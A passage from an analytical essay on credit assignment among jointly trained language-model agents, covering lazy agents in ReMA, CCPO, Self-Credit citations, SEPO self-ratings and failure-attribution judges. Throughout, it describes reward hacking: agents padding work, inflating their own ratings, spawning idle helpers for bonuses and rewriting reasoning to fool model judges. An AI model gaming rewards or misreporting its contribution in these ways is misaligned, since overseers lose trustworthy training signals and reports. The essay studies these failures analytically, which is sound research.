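The mechanism is plausible, but as Starlight recognizes in describing the mathematics, backpropagation strengthens a motive only to the extent that it makes the rewarded words more likely, not merely because it is active. Starlight also thinks the model was probably not doing this strategically in normal training, so the idea is closer to unintentional hijacking than to Hubinger's scenario. A follow-up, *Character training induces motivation clarification*, reports that training GPT-4.1 to have a particular character made it explain its motives in a similar way. This suggests where the habit might come from, but the follow-up does not test whether the habit changes what later training reinforces.

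### A predictor that nothing else can corrupt

Demski's own worry is about what a system needs before it can assign credit at all. When a system makes a prediction, the outcome provides the correct answer, which can be used to correct the system. When a system acts and receives a reward, the reward doesn't identify which actions earned it or what the system would have received for acting differently. Demski calls this difference the gradient gap.

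The usual way to bridge the gap is to have one part of the system learn to predict how much reward is coming and another learn to act on those predictions. Demski points out that policy gradient training, which seems to avoid the need for a predictor, relies on dividing experience into self-contained episodes or returning to the same situations many times. An animal or a company can't repeat the same year many times to average out luck.

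If a system acts on its predictions, the part that acts must not be able to alter the predictor for its own benefit. The announcer that wrote "source checked" shows what happens when it can. Demski concludes that learning to act seems to require an "incorruptible" predictor that is trained only for accuracy and supplies the credit for everything else. Lenat protected a layer of EURISKO for a similar reason.

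Demski finds this design unsatisfying and describes the whole argument as conjecture. Using two learning systems with different aims looks like a workaround, and an agent that treated every part of itself as a means to its goals would have a reason to tamper with the predictor. Evolution shows that a system can learn to act without a predictor, because reproduction selects among organisms. But evolution works by letting organisms die, so it can't guide an individual during its lifetime.

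The practical objection is harder to avoid. No predictor can predict everything, so something has to decide which questions matter and how much computation to give each. These decisions depend on what is useful, which the system can learn only from the results of its actions. If the acting part influences them, parasites can get back in. Otherwise, the predictor may stay free of parasites but use its computation on questions that don't help the system act.

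## Do language models trained on a shared reward free-ride?

Teams of language models usually train on a shared reward. As in the example of the announcer's two polite lines, such a reward does not, on average, strengthen choices that don't affect the result. Yet some jointly trained agents end up contributing almost nothing, so something other than sharing the reward equally must be the cause.

### The footballer who stops shooting

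The problem is older than language models. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, trained pairs of simulated agents to cooperate in small mazes for a team reward. When a single learner controlled both agents, it could learn a policy in which one agent worked and the other was "lazy". They explained that once one agent becomes useful, the other's exploration interferes with it and lowers the team's reward, so training discourages that exploration.

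They illustrate this with a football team of two, rewarded for goals. Suppose the better player scores with 30% of shots and the weaker player with 10%. Each shot the weaker player takes in the other's place loses the team 0.2 goals on average, so training teaches that player to stop shooting. The score rises at once, but the weaker player never gets the practice that might have led to a better team. Credit is assigned correctly here, because those shots did lower the score, but the fault lies in judging a beginner by its present skill.

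Sunehag and colleagues' remedy, value decomposition, gives each agent its own estimate of future reward, based only on what that agent observes. The estimates have to add up to a good prediction of the team's reward:

Q(team) ≈ Q₁ + Q₂

Backpropagation passes the error in the sum to both estimates, so each agent learns from a signal tied to its own observations. This worked much better than a single central learner or two independent ones. Running the same network in both agents also helped, because then one agent can't be skilled while the other isn't.

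A sum can't represent every kind of teamwork, though. If a door opens only when both agents push, and they try all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum predicts 0.75 when both push and 0.25 when only one does. The true values are 1 and 0, so an agent that pushes alone gets credit even though the door stays shut.

### A planner and a silent partner

Zhang and colleagues trained their planning agent and reasoning agent with ReMA. The two agents take turns on a mathematics problem, and ReMA gives every turn the same credit, calculated as in GRPO.

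The researchers had expected turn-taking to discourage laziness, because a poor reply leaves the partner with less to work with. But the reasoning agent often left its reply blank or repeated what the planner had written. In one example, the pair had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner noticed the two Ls, missed the two Es and calculated 7!/2! = 2520. The reasoning agent wrote nothing. The planner declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent then gave 2520 as the answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1260. A partner that checked the letters could have caught the mistake.

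Zhang and colleagues measured laziness by blocking the model's attention to one step at a time. Attention is how a language model uses earlier text, so the block prevented the model from using that step when predicting what came next. They compared the model's predictions for the next step with and without the block. If the predictions barely changed, the blocked step had little influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell steadily towards zero, while the planner's grew.

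Influence differs from contribution. A wrong calculation that misleads the planner has a lot of influence, and a correct check may have very little because it only confirms the plan. But a blank reply has almost no influence and contributes almost nothing, so low measured influence is still reasonable evidence of the kind of laziness in the ELLIPSE example.

The test scores are weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared four configurations on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

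| Configuration | Score (%) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 75.0 | 375 |
| Pair trained with ReMA | 74.4 | 372 |
| ReMA with prompts against trivial replies | 75.6 | 378 |
| Zhang and colleagues' revised training | 78.4 | 392 |

With 500 problems, chance can easily move a score by two points, so the first three results are indistinguishable. The revised method solved 20 more problems than ReMA, which is a more convincing difference.

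With a 7-billion-parameter model, ReMA raised the pair's average score over seven benchmarks from 50.2% to 52.0%, but training the same model to work alone gave 55.1%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the pair rose from 30.6% to 42.6%, while the single agent reached 45.7%. The shared reward therefore improved the pairs' scores, but the second agent contributed too little to be worth adding. The revised method beat the single agent at both sizes, averaging 58.4% with the larger model and 48.1% with the smaller.

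### A bias towards short exchanges

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a division in ReMA's training formula. To stop long exchanges from dominating, the program divides the update for each turn by the number of turns, T:

update for a turn = Z / T

Z is the update the turn would have received without the division. Take two exchanges that start the same way and earn the same reward, a short one (S) and a long one (L). The ratio of their updates is:

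(update in S) / (update in L) = (T_L / T_S) × (Z_S / Z_L)

If the short exchange has two turns, the long one has six, and Z is the same in both, each turn in the short exchange gets three times the update of a turn in the long one. Z would have to be at least three times as large in the long exchange to offset this. Zhang and colleagues also counted turns during the first 20 training steps and found that exchanges with blank or copied replies were consistently shorter. So when both exchanges are correct, training favors the one with blank or copied replies.

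The proof supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws from it. The paper says that when a short and a long exchange both fail, the short one is penalized less, but its formula implies the opposite. Each turn takes half the blame in a failed two-turn exchange and a sixth in a failed six-turn exchange. If lazy and careful replies succeed equally often, the extra credit for short successes and the extra blame for short failures cancel on average, because the program measures every score against the average for the question.

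The division can still favor laziness at first. In the following hypothetical case, the reasoning agent chooses equally often among three kinds of reply, and the average success rate is 60%.

| Reply | Turns | Success rate | Compared with the average | Divided by turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 2 | 70% | +0.10 | +0.050 |
| Careful | 6 | 80% | +0.20 | +0.033 |
| Confused | 4 | 30% | −0.30 | −0.075 |

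Careful replies are the most successful, but blank ones gain faster until the confused replies have disappeared. If the agent then uses the other two equally often, the average is 75%, so blank replies get −0.025 and careful ones +0.008. Training moves back towards careful replies, unless they have become too rare for the program to sample.

The experiments also point to more than one cause. When Zhang and colleagues put the division back into their revised method, the score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, fell from 62.5% to 55.0%, and the score on OlympiadBench fell from 52.3% to 47.9%. Removing a separate bonus for influential steps instead lowered the scores slightly more, to 52.5% and 45.3%. The team also reports that removing the division from ReMA reduces the laziness but does not end it.

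### Unearned credit or a biased objective?

The silent reasoning agent is a free rider, since it receives the planner's credit while adding almost nothing. But sharing the credit probably didn't cause its silence, because an equal share rewards full replies as much as blank ones.

Redundancy is probably a second cause, alongside the division. The planner is the same model as its partner, and its original instructions did not forbid it to calculate. Once the planner does all the work, a blank reply from its partner doesn't lower the pair's reward on most problems, so training does little to correct it. Consistent with this, the gap in influence narrowed under the prompts against trivial replies, which required the planner to leave the final answer to its partner and barred the partner from sending a blank.

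The training runs were also unstable. The reward of the 7-billion-parameter pair fell to zero after about 150 steps, and the 3-billion-parameter pair collapsed after 20. Zhang and colleagues attribute the instability to laziness because their revised method stayed stable, but that method changed several things at once.

The revised method adds a small bonus for steps that change what comes next. Zhang and colleagues call this bonus "Shapley-inspired", but it averages over similar steps from other attempts and doesn't test different groups of agents, which a Shapley value requires. An agent could exploit the bonus by making any surprising remark that its partner has to answer, although the higher test scores suggest that this wasn't a serious problem here. An alternative that used a separate model to score every turn failed much faster. Its training collapsed after 30 steps, which Zhang and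 colleagues blame on reward hacking.

### Nine agents on one reward

If a shared reward were enough to make agents idle, the problem should be worse in larger teams. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents: a chief executive and up to eight specialists. All the agents use the same weights, and every word they write receives the same collective credit, with no estimate of each agent's contribution.

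The organisations' average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%, and the share with at least one review of a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67%. Offering help isn't the same as contributing, but the trend is the opposite of the one in ReMA.

Several differences could explain the contrast. Zarov and colleagues set a time limit on each run, so an idle specialist wastes time the team could use to earn more. Their tasks also involve more work to divide up than a short mathematics problem does. Shared weights can't explain the contrast, because ReMA's agents shared weights too. Zarov and colleagues did not test these factors separately.

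They also did not remove individual agents, but they did vary how many specialists the trained model could hire:

| Benchmark | None | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |

Raising the limit from four specialists to eight increased scores by 2.8 points on the professional tasks but lowered them by 6.2 on proofs and 5.9 on software. Some of the extra specialists therefore did more harm than good as a group, although each received full credit during training. Extra computation also accounts for much of the benefit of teamwork. Where the organisation beat a single agent, a single agent required to write as much text as the whole organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain.

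Zarov and colleagues penalized organisations that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so the size of a team shows little about how useful its members are. Such incentives can directly reward the use of idle agents. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes "pseudo-parallelism", in which a coordinating agent earns a bonus for parallel work by creating helpers that do nothing useful. The developers of the model Kimi K2.5 countered this with an extra reward term and a measure that distinguishes real parallel progress from padding. According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers also trained only the coordinator and left the helpers' weights fixed, partly because it was unclear how to divide the credit.

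### When effort has a private cost

Economists usually mean something else by free riding. In Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of teams, members choose how much costly effort to make and share the result. Effort is worthwhile for the team if it adds more than it costs, but for the member only if

share × added value > cost

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested whether language models follow this rule. An agent could answer its own question for 0.35 points, or give up those points, plus a fee, to discover a danger in its partner's task. The discovery added 1 point for the two agents to divide. With a fee of 0.10, investigating meant giving up 0.45 points in total, so it always benefited the team but benefited the agent only if its share was above 45%.

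GPT-5.6 Sol never investigated when its share was just below the break-even point, and always did when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the break-even point less strictly and investigated in 46.3% of all cases where doing so lost it points. Fable 5 investigated in 97.9% of such cases. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 could both work out which option earned more points, so they had not miscalculated. In some of their explanations, they acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

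These models free-ride or cooperate in response to payoffs described in the prompt. Joint training on a shared reward creates no conflict between an agent's reward and the team's, because each agent's training reward rises by the full amount of the team's gain. A conflict would arise if the designer also penalized each agent individually, for example for the length of its own messages.

Training on collective rewards doesn't reliably make models generous when giving leaves them individually worse off. In a game where agents could keep their tokens or give them to a common pool, Zarov and colleagues' model gave about half its tokens at training step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150, and about half at step 200. When agents could punish one another, giving stayed between 94% and 97%.

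### Paying for the difference

Difference rewards, which Tumer and Wolpert studied in the early 2000s, give each agent its marginal contribution instead of a share of the total. This contribution is the team's score minus the score the team would get without the agent. In the quiz program, the searcher would receive 55 points and the announcer none. An agent can't change the subtracted score, so it can increase its reward only by increasing the team's score. If the searcher improves and the program scores 92 instead of 90, the searcher's reward also rises by 2 points.

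Sunehag and colleagues considered these rewards easy to learn from but often impractical, because calculating them requires knowing the whole system's state. When language models only exchange text, a program can run the team again without one agent's message. Li and colleagues do this in Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization (CCPO). For each question, the program samples four answers from the Thinker and Solver together and four from the Solver alone. The Thinker's credit is based on the difference between a joint result and a solo result. The program rescales this difference and compares it with the average for the question.

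The Solver, which can't be removed, receives a mixture of the joint and solo scores, and the joint score counts for more when the Thinker has been useful in the past. If the Thinker's average contribution has been zero, each score counts for half. This keeps the Solver able to work alone, which leaves the Thinker less to contribute as the Solver improves.

Li and colleagues trained four models with a shared reward and with CCPO, using GRPO for the updates. Each cell shows the shared-reward score followed by the CCPO score, in percent:

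| Model | MATH500 | AIME25 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | – | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | – | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 13.3 → 10.0 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 13.3 → 6.7 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

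CCPO won 13 of the 18 comparisons. The large swings on AMC23 involve few problems, since the set has only 40 and a 10-point change is four problems. On MATH500, CCPO gained 1.0 to 2.2 points with every model, which is consistent but small for single training runs. The advantage also depended on the update method. With an alternative called GSPO, OLMo 3 7B scored 87.0% on MATH500 with a shared reward and 84.4% with CCPO.

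The shared reward did better in these experiments than we would expect if it made agents lazy. It raised Qwen3 4B's score on MATH500 from 46.4% to 78.0%. Qwen2.5 7B, whose score fell slightly in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, improved here from 74.4% to 75.4%.

### What CCPO's theorem proves

Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result leaves the Thinker's expected update unchanged. The Solver's solo attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so the subtracted term averages to zero, for the same reason that the announcer's expected update was zero. On average, CCPO therefore pushes a lazy Thinker towards useful work no harder than a shared reward does. Its proven benefit is lower variance (less random noise in each update), and this holds only if the solo result is a better reference point than zero.

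Zero is an easy standard to beat, because GRPO already subtracts the average score for the question. Suppose the pair answers a question correctly 80% of the time and the Solver alone 60%. Noise grows roughly with the average square of the credit that multiplies each update:

| Credit for the Thinker | Average square |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.80 |
| Reward minus one solo result | 0.44 |
| Reward minus the average for the question | 0.16 |

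Subtracting the solo result improves on using the raw reward, as the theorem allows, but subtracting the ordinary average works better. CCPO then also subtracts a group average, which removes the solo results' average effect and leaves only their random variation.

For example, suppose the pair answers a question correctly all four times, while the Solver alone succeeds three times and fails once. Under a shared reward, all four attempts score the same, so nothing changes. Under CCPO, the differences between the pair's scores and the Solver's are 0, 0, 0 and 1. After the program subtracts their average, one of the Thinker's messages gains credit and the other three lose it, though the program paired that one message with the Solver's failure by chance. Subtracting the average thus turns the zeros into penalties, although Li and colleagues argue that a redundant Thinker gets no update because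 its difference is zero. The effect cancels over many questions, so it adds noise rather than bias.

If the gains in the table are more than luck, they must then have another source. CCPO also changes the Solver's reward, and Li and colleagues do not test the two changes separately. When they removed the Thinker after CCPO training, the MATH500 score fell from 61.0% to 56.4% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 77.6% to 76.0% for Qwen2.5 7B, so the Thinkers contributed a little. Without the same test on pairs trained with a shared reward, we can't tell whether CCPO made the Thinkers contribute more.

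### Where removal tests fail

Marginal contributions can mislead even without noise. If two components can each do the whole job, like the quiz program's identical calculators, both score zero, so a designer who deleted every component with a score of zero would leave nothing to do that job. Deleting one component at a time and repeating the test avoids this, but the order of testing then determines which one remains.

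Shapley values handle this case better. If the job is worth 1, whichever component arrives first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 1/2 on average.

But this rewards copying. If the owner of one component adds a clone, each of the three components arrives first a third of the time and receives 1/3. The owner now gets 2/3, and the rival's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. With nine copies, the owner would get 90%. The extra credit is unearned, because the team does no better than before.

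Cloning a component lowers its owner's share of the credit when the job needs two different components. Suppose a searcher and a calculator are both necessary, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the searcher's owner adds a clone, the calculator completes the team whenever it is not the first to arrive, which happens in two thirds of the orders. The calculator's value rises to 2/3, and the two searchers share the remaining 1/3. Copying therefore helps components that can replace their rivals but hurts those that need a partner. A designer can prevent gains from cloning by treating identical copies as one component, but an owner could disguise a copy with small changes.

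Removal tests can also exaggerate a component's value. For example, a team might learn to wait for a dispatcher to write "ready" before every task. If the team scores 80 with the dispatcher and 0 without it, the dispatcher's marginal contribution is 80, even though a team trained without one might also score 80. The memory-setting agent in the maze looked essential for a similar reason. To expose this dependence, a designer has to let the other components retrain after the removal, which takes far more computation than one extra run. CCPO's Solver practises alone throughout training, which makes it less likely to depend on the Thinker in this way.

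The result also depends on what replaces the component. Zhang's survey of credit assignment defines an action's credit as the difference in outcome between that action and a stated substitute, starting from the same situation and continuing by the same procedure. Suppose a team answers correctly 70% of the time with a certain plan, 60% with no plan and 75% with a typical plan. The plan's credit is +10 points against no plan and −5 against a typical one. Returning to the same situation can also be difficult, because feeding the same text back to a model doesn't undo changes an agent has already made to a website or database. Only four of the survey's 56 main methods deal with credit among several agents.

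A component that is redundant in the test cases can be essential in others. Malenfant used GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score, on the game with hidden dangers. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents that investigated fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training cases, the most attractive option was always the dangerous one, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. This made investigating redundant, so a removal test on those cases would have given it no credit. When Malenfant changed which options were dangerous, success fell to 12.5% and then to zero.

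Malenfant's own method, CREDIT, gives credit for investigating by replaying pairs of cases that look identical but contain different hidden dangers. No fixed guess can be right in both, so investigating makes a measurable difference. Models trained this way kept investigating when the pattern changed, although the smaller ones often failed to use what they found. In most real tasks, nobody knows in advance which hidden fact matters, so designers can't build such pairs.

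## What happens when models judge their own contribution?

Asking a model which of its steps helped takes much less computation than rerunning the system without them, and a language model can often give a sensible answer. But the component that receives the credit then also helps assign it, as H59 did when it added its name to other rules' discoveries.

### A model that cites its own steps

In *Self-Credit* (2026), Yin, Yin and colleagues trained search agents this way at Meta. An agent answers a hard question by searching a document collection and opening pages, often for dozens of steps. Whenever its working text reaches about 16,000 tokens, it writes a summary and continues from the summary alone. In the last line of the summary, the agent names the steps it considers decisive, and if the final answer is right, the training program can give those steps larger updates.

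One test question asked for a viral song by a rapper who was born in October and joined a gang at 14. The agent searched once and opened two pages about $tupid Young, who recorded the right song. It then opened two pages about a different rapper, Lil Durk. Ordinary GRPO would give all five steps the same credit for a correct answer. A good citation line would list the pages about $tupid Young and leave out the pages about Lil Durk.

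Yin and colleagues warn that the model could cite every step, which would make the citations useless for telling which steps mattered. They prompt the model to cite two to five steps and "NEVER every turn". An attempt with an empty citation line loses its whole reward, but the format check doesn't reject a long list of citations.

The main safeguard is a comparison across 16 attempts at the same question. Two searches count as the same step if they return mostly the same documents, and two page openings count as the same if they open the same document. The program then multiplies each cited step's update by a weight that depends on which attempts cite that step:

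| Attempts that cite the step | Weight in a successful attempt | Weight in a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more successes, no failures | 2.5 | – |
| One success, no failures | 1.5 | – |
| Both successes and failures | 1 | 1 |
| One failure, no successes | – | 1 |
| Two or more failures, no successes | – | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |

Steps that the model doesn't cite keep a weight of 1. If the model cited everything in every attempt, common steps would fall into the third row and lose their bonus.

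### How a useless step can gain from citations

The weights can disrupt the cancellation that normally protects policy gradient training. The version of GRPO used here also divides each attempt's credit by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's scores vary. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each step in a successful attempt gets +1.73 and each step in a failed one gets −0.58. A useless step that appears in all 16 gains 1.73 four times and loses 0.58 twelve times, so its total credit is zero.

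Now suppose the model always cites this useless step, and the program multiplies the updates of cited steps by 1.5 in successful attempts only. The gains grow by half and the losses stay the same, so the step gains 0.22 per attempt on average and becomes more common than alternatives that the model cites less often.

The comparison across attempts removes some of this unearned credit. The table shows the average update for a useless step that appears, with a citation, in one, two or all of the 16 attempts:

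| Attempts with the step | No comparison | With comparison, early in training | With comparison, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| 2 | +0.22 | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| 16 | +0.22 | 0 | 0 |

So the safeguard works well against a useless habit that appears everywhere, but does nothing about a useless step that appears only once. Its effect on steps that appear twice weakens as the penalty for repeated failures falls to 1.

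The program gives the text of a summary the same weight whichever steps its citation line names, so training does not directly reward over-citing. The cited steps receive the credit, so the hijacker is more likely to be a kind of step that looks important in a summary.

### Steps that only accompany success

A step that the model cites only in successful attempts gets the largest boost, whether or not it caused the success. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, a useless step that appears in two random attempts has a 5% chance of appearing only in successful ones. If 12 succeed, the chance is 55%, although each success then counts for less.

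Some useless steps accompany success for reasons other than chance. Suppose the agent often rereads a page after finding the answer on it. It can only reread the page in attempts that found it, so the rereading appears only in successful attempts. If the summaries cite the rereading, it receives a weight of 2.5, the same as the search that found the page. The rereading is then like a parasite in the bucket brigade. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by assuming steps contribute independently, even though opening a document depends on the search that found it.

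The comparison also counts a search only when the model cites it. If a useless search occurs in every attempt but the model cites it only when an answer seems close, the failed attempts may never count against that search. The model has no access to the reward when it writes its summaries, but it may well have some information about how the attempt is going.

### Do the citations carry information?

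Yin and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches of a fixed document collection. They trained on 747 questions and tested on 83. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, answered 3.6% correctly before training, 27.7% after ordinary GRPO and 40.6% after Self-Credit. They then changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
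|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.6 | 47.0 |
| Credits all steps instead of cited ones | 27.7 | 42.2 |
| Credits random steps | 32.5 | 38.6 |
| No comparison across attempts | 28.9 | 41.0 |
| No bonus removal for mixed outcomes | 31.3 | 41.0 |
| No extra penalty for repeated failures | 26.5 | 34.9 |

One test question is worth 1.2 points, so small gaps mean little. Random steps scored higher than all steps with the smaller model and lower with the larger one, which looks like noise. But the model's own citations scored higher than either at both sizes. With Qwen3-8B, they led random steps by about 7 questions and all steps by about 11.

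Yin and colleagues also checked the citations against an outside standard. BrowseComp-Plus marks the documents that contain each answer, so they could test whether the cited searches had found those documents. They used the F1 score, which is high only if most cited steps are relevant and most relevant steps are cited. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 58.1, compared with 41.4 for citing every step and 32.6 for citing steps at random, so its judgement of its own steps was far from perfect but still useful.

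### Two agents that rate themselves and each other

Li and colleagues, who developed CCPO, also tried a cheaper method that needs no second run. In Self-Evaluated Credit for Policy Optimization (SEPO), the Thinker and the Solver each rate their own work and their partner's on a fixed scale. The program averages an agent's rating of itself with its partner's rating of it, using preset weights. It then divides each agent's result by the sum for both agents to get that agent's share of the credit. The rewards are:

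right answer: 1 + 0.2 × (share − average share)

wrong answer: −1 − 0.2 × (share − average share)

The average share is the agent's mean share over several attempts at the same question. Because a share lies between 0 and 1, the ratings can change a reward by at most 0.2, and a wrong answer can never get a higher reward than a right one. For a wrong answer, a larger share means more blame.

Subtracting the average means that a model gains nothing from constant self-praise. Suppose the Thinker always rates itself 5 out of 5 and the Solver 1, while the Solver always rates both of them 3. If self-ratings and partner ratings count equally, the Thinker averages 4 and the Solver 2, so the Thinker's share is two thirds in every attempt. Its average share is also two thirds, so its bonus is zero.

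Li and colleagues make this subtraction optional, but constant praise would also fail without it. Each right answer would get a reward of 1 + 0.2 × share, and each wrong answer would get the negative of that. A constant share would therefore multiply all the rewards by the same number, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation.

### When every attempt has the same outcome

The same division cancels the effect of the 0.2 limit whenever all the attempts at a question succeed or all of them fail. For example, if four attempts are all correct and every rating is 3, except that the Thinker once gives itself a 4, its share in that attempt is 3.5/6.5, or 54%, instead of 50%. The Thinker's reward is 1.006 for that attempt and 0.998 for each of the other three.

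These rewards are almost equal, but GRPO subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, which is only 0.003. The results are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. The Thinker would get exactly the same updates if all four ratings were equal and only one attempt had succeeded, so one extra point of self-praise counts as much as the group's only right answer. Changing the 0.2 to 0.02 would make almost no difference, because the division cancels that factor too.

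This can happen often. Li and colleagues sampled four attempts per question, and one of the models they trained with SEPO, OLMo 3 7B, reached 87% on MATH500. At that success rate, all four attempts would have the same outcome on at least 57% of questions. A shared reward would produce no update on those questions, so under SEPO the ratings would decide the whole update.

If training also adjusts the words in which agents give their ratings, self-ratings rise on questions that the pair always gets right, because an attempt with a higher self-rating gains credit. Eventually the agent always gives itself the maximum, which brings no further credit but leaves the ratings with no information about who helped. On questions that the pair always gets wrong, the incentive is reversed, and agents learn to disclaim responsibility. Ignoring the ratings when all outcomes match would prevent this, as would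 dividing by a fixed number instead of the group's standard deviation.

We can't tell from the published results whether this happened. Li and colleagues ran 15 tests comparing SEPO with GSPO, which uses a shared reward and normalizes rewards in the same way. SEPO scored higher in six, lower in three and the same in six. The largest gain (10 percentage points) and the largest loss (7.5 points) were both on AMC23, where they amount to only four problems and three problems. These were single runs, and Li and colleagues did not report how the ratings changed during training.

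### Do models flatter themselves before training?

A ratchet needs some variation in self-ratings to start, but not an initial bias. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found little bias in how language models rated themselves in a game played in pairs, where a round could end in a harvest or a capture. After each round, players said how much of the outcome was due to them. Human players in the safer position claimed 47% of the credit for a harvest but accepted only 30% of the blame for a capture. Language models in the same position claimed 43.4% of the credit and accepted 43.0% of the blame. But they chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of rounds, so their answers may reflect caution more than honesty.

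Models look less even-handed when a prompt gives them a role to defend. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 accounts of failures between two agents, where each failure had more than one plausible cause. They asked each model about every failure twice, once in the role of the agent that had acted and once in the role of an outside reviewer. In 23% to 31% of cases, depending on the model, it blamed outside circumstances when it was the agent and blamed the agent when it was the reviewer. The reverse happened in only 3% to 10% of cases.

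In SEPO, an agent and its partner may therefore disagree because of their roles, even when they see the same evidence. Averaging their ratings reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Training on failures with known causes can help, though most collaborations have no labels for the true cause. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way on financial questions identified the cause in 71.2% of cases, against 54.9% for a much larger model that considered both roles.

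### How well does a separate judge find the mistake?

A designer can ask another model, instead of the agents themselves, to read the record and judge each agent's contribution. Researchers call this failure attribution when the run has failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual measures. Step accuracy is how often the judge names the exact step that caused the failure, and agent accuracy is how often it names the right agent.

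Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three systems and had experts mark the decisive step, defined as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. This need not be the first mistake. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent lets it through, the experts mark the checker's step as decisive.

When the judge had the complete record and the correct answer to the task, it named the right agent in 65.9% of runs but the decisive step in only 30.3%. Letting it rerun parts of the system raised step accuracy to 33.3%. Step accuracy fell to 26.1% without the correct answer. When the judge had the correct answer but saw only what the agents wrote, and not their instructions and inputs, it found the decisive step in 17% of runs.

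The task is difficult partly because the question itself is hard. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' independent answers reached 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still reports much lower step accuracy than agent accuracy for every method it tested.

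A judge that identifies the decisive step 30% of the time could still be useful for training. Suppose a run has 40 steps and the judge's mistakes fall evenly on the other 39. The decisive step then receives 30% of the blame on average, and each of the others receives less than 2%. Over many runs, the mistakes are noise, much like the luck in a shared reward.

Mistakes that a component can influence are more serious, because they don't average out. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the rate at which model judges accepted failed runs by up to 90%. A judge that reads agents' own accounts therefore gives the agents some of the influence that SEPO gives them openly.

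One alternative is to use records that agents can't rewrite. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, trained models that design and run workflows, which are networks of agents and tools. Their program reads the execution record and charges each role for its own faulty parts:

credit = −(faulty parts the role wrote) / (all parts the role wrote)

A role that wrote four parts, one of them faulty, gets −0.25. Adding this term raised average accuracy by only about 0.7 points, but it required no judge and no extra runs. However, the role can halve its penalty to −0.125 by adding four trivial parts that never fail, unless another term in the reward discourages padding.

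### A case where equal credit did better

Assigning credit more finely can also give worse results than not assigning it at all, even if nobody manipulates the credit. *AEL* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) studied an agent that manages a portfolio of ten stocks. The agent's language model stays fixed while the system around it learns which past experiences to retrieve. That system's three modules are a planner, a set of tools and a memory.

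Xu and colleagues compared three ways of assigning credit. The simplest, uniform credit, gave every module the result of the episode. The second combined the module's record of useful outputs, the change in score when a default replaced it, and its Shapley value. The third asked a language model to divide the credit. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability. Uniform credit reached 2.13, the language model's credit 1.49 and the combined formula 1.04.

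The setup makes this result less surprising. In the standard configuration, only the memory module learned from these rewards, while the planner and tools stayed fixed. The system had to choose among a handful of ways to retrieve memories, and the average result of the episodes that used each one was already a fairly good guide. The finer schemes replaced half of that signal with an estimate based partly on the fraction of retrieved memories that the system marked as useful, which can be high even in an episode that loses money.

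The comparison is also fragile. The test covered 28 episodes, repeated with five random seeds. An earlier version of the code had errors in its credit calculations and gave 1.96 for uniform credit, 1.87 for the language model and 1.51 for the formula. In that version, the language model beat uniform credit on three of the five seeds but lost on average because of one very bad run. For the repaired code, the paper's appendix gives −0.53 for the language model and −0.07 for the formula, which contradicts the paper's main results. Uniform credit came first each time, so the study gives fair reason not to assume that more detailed credit is better. It provides little evidence about teams in which several components learn at once.

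### Has any model learned to credit itself?

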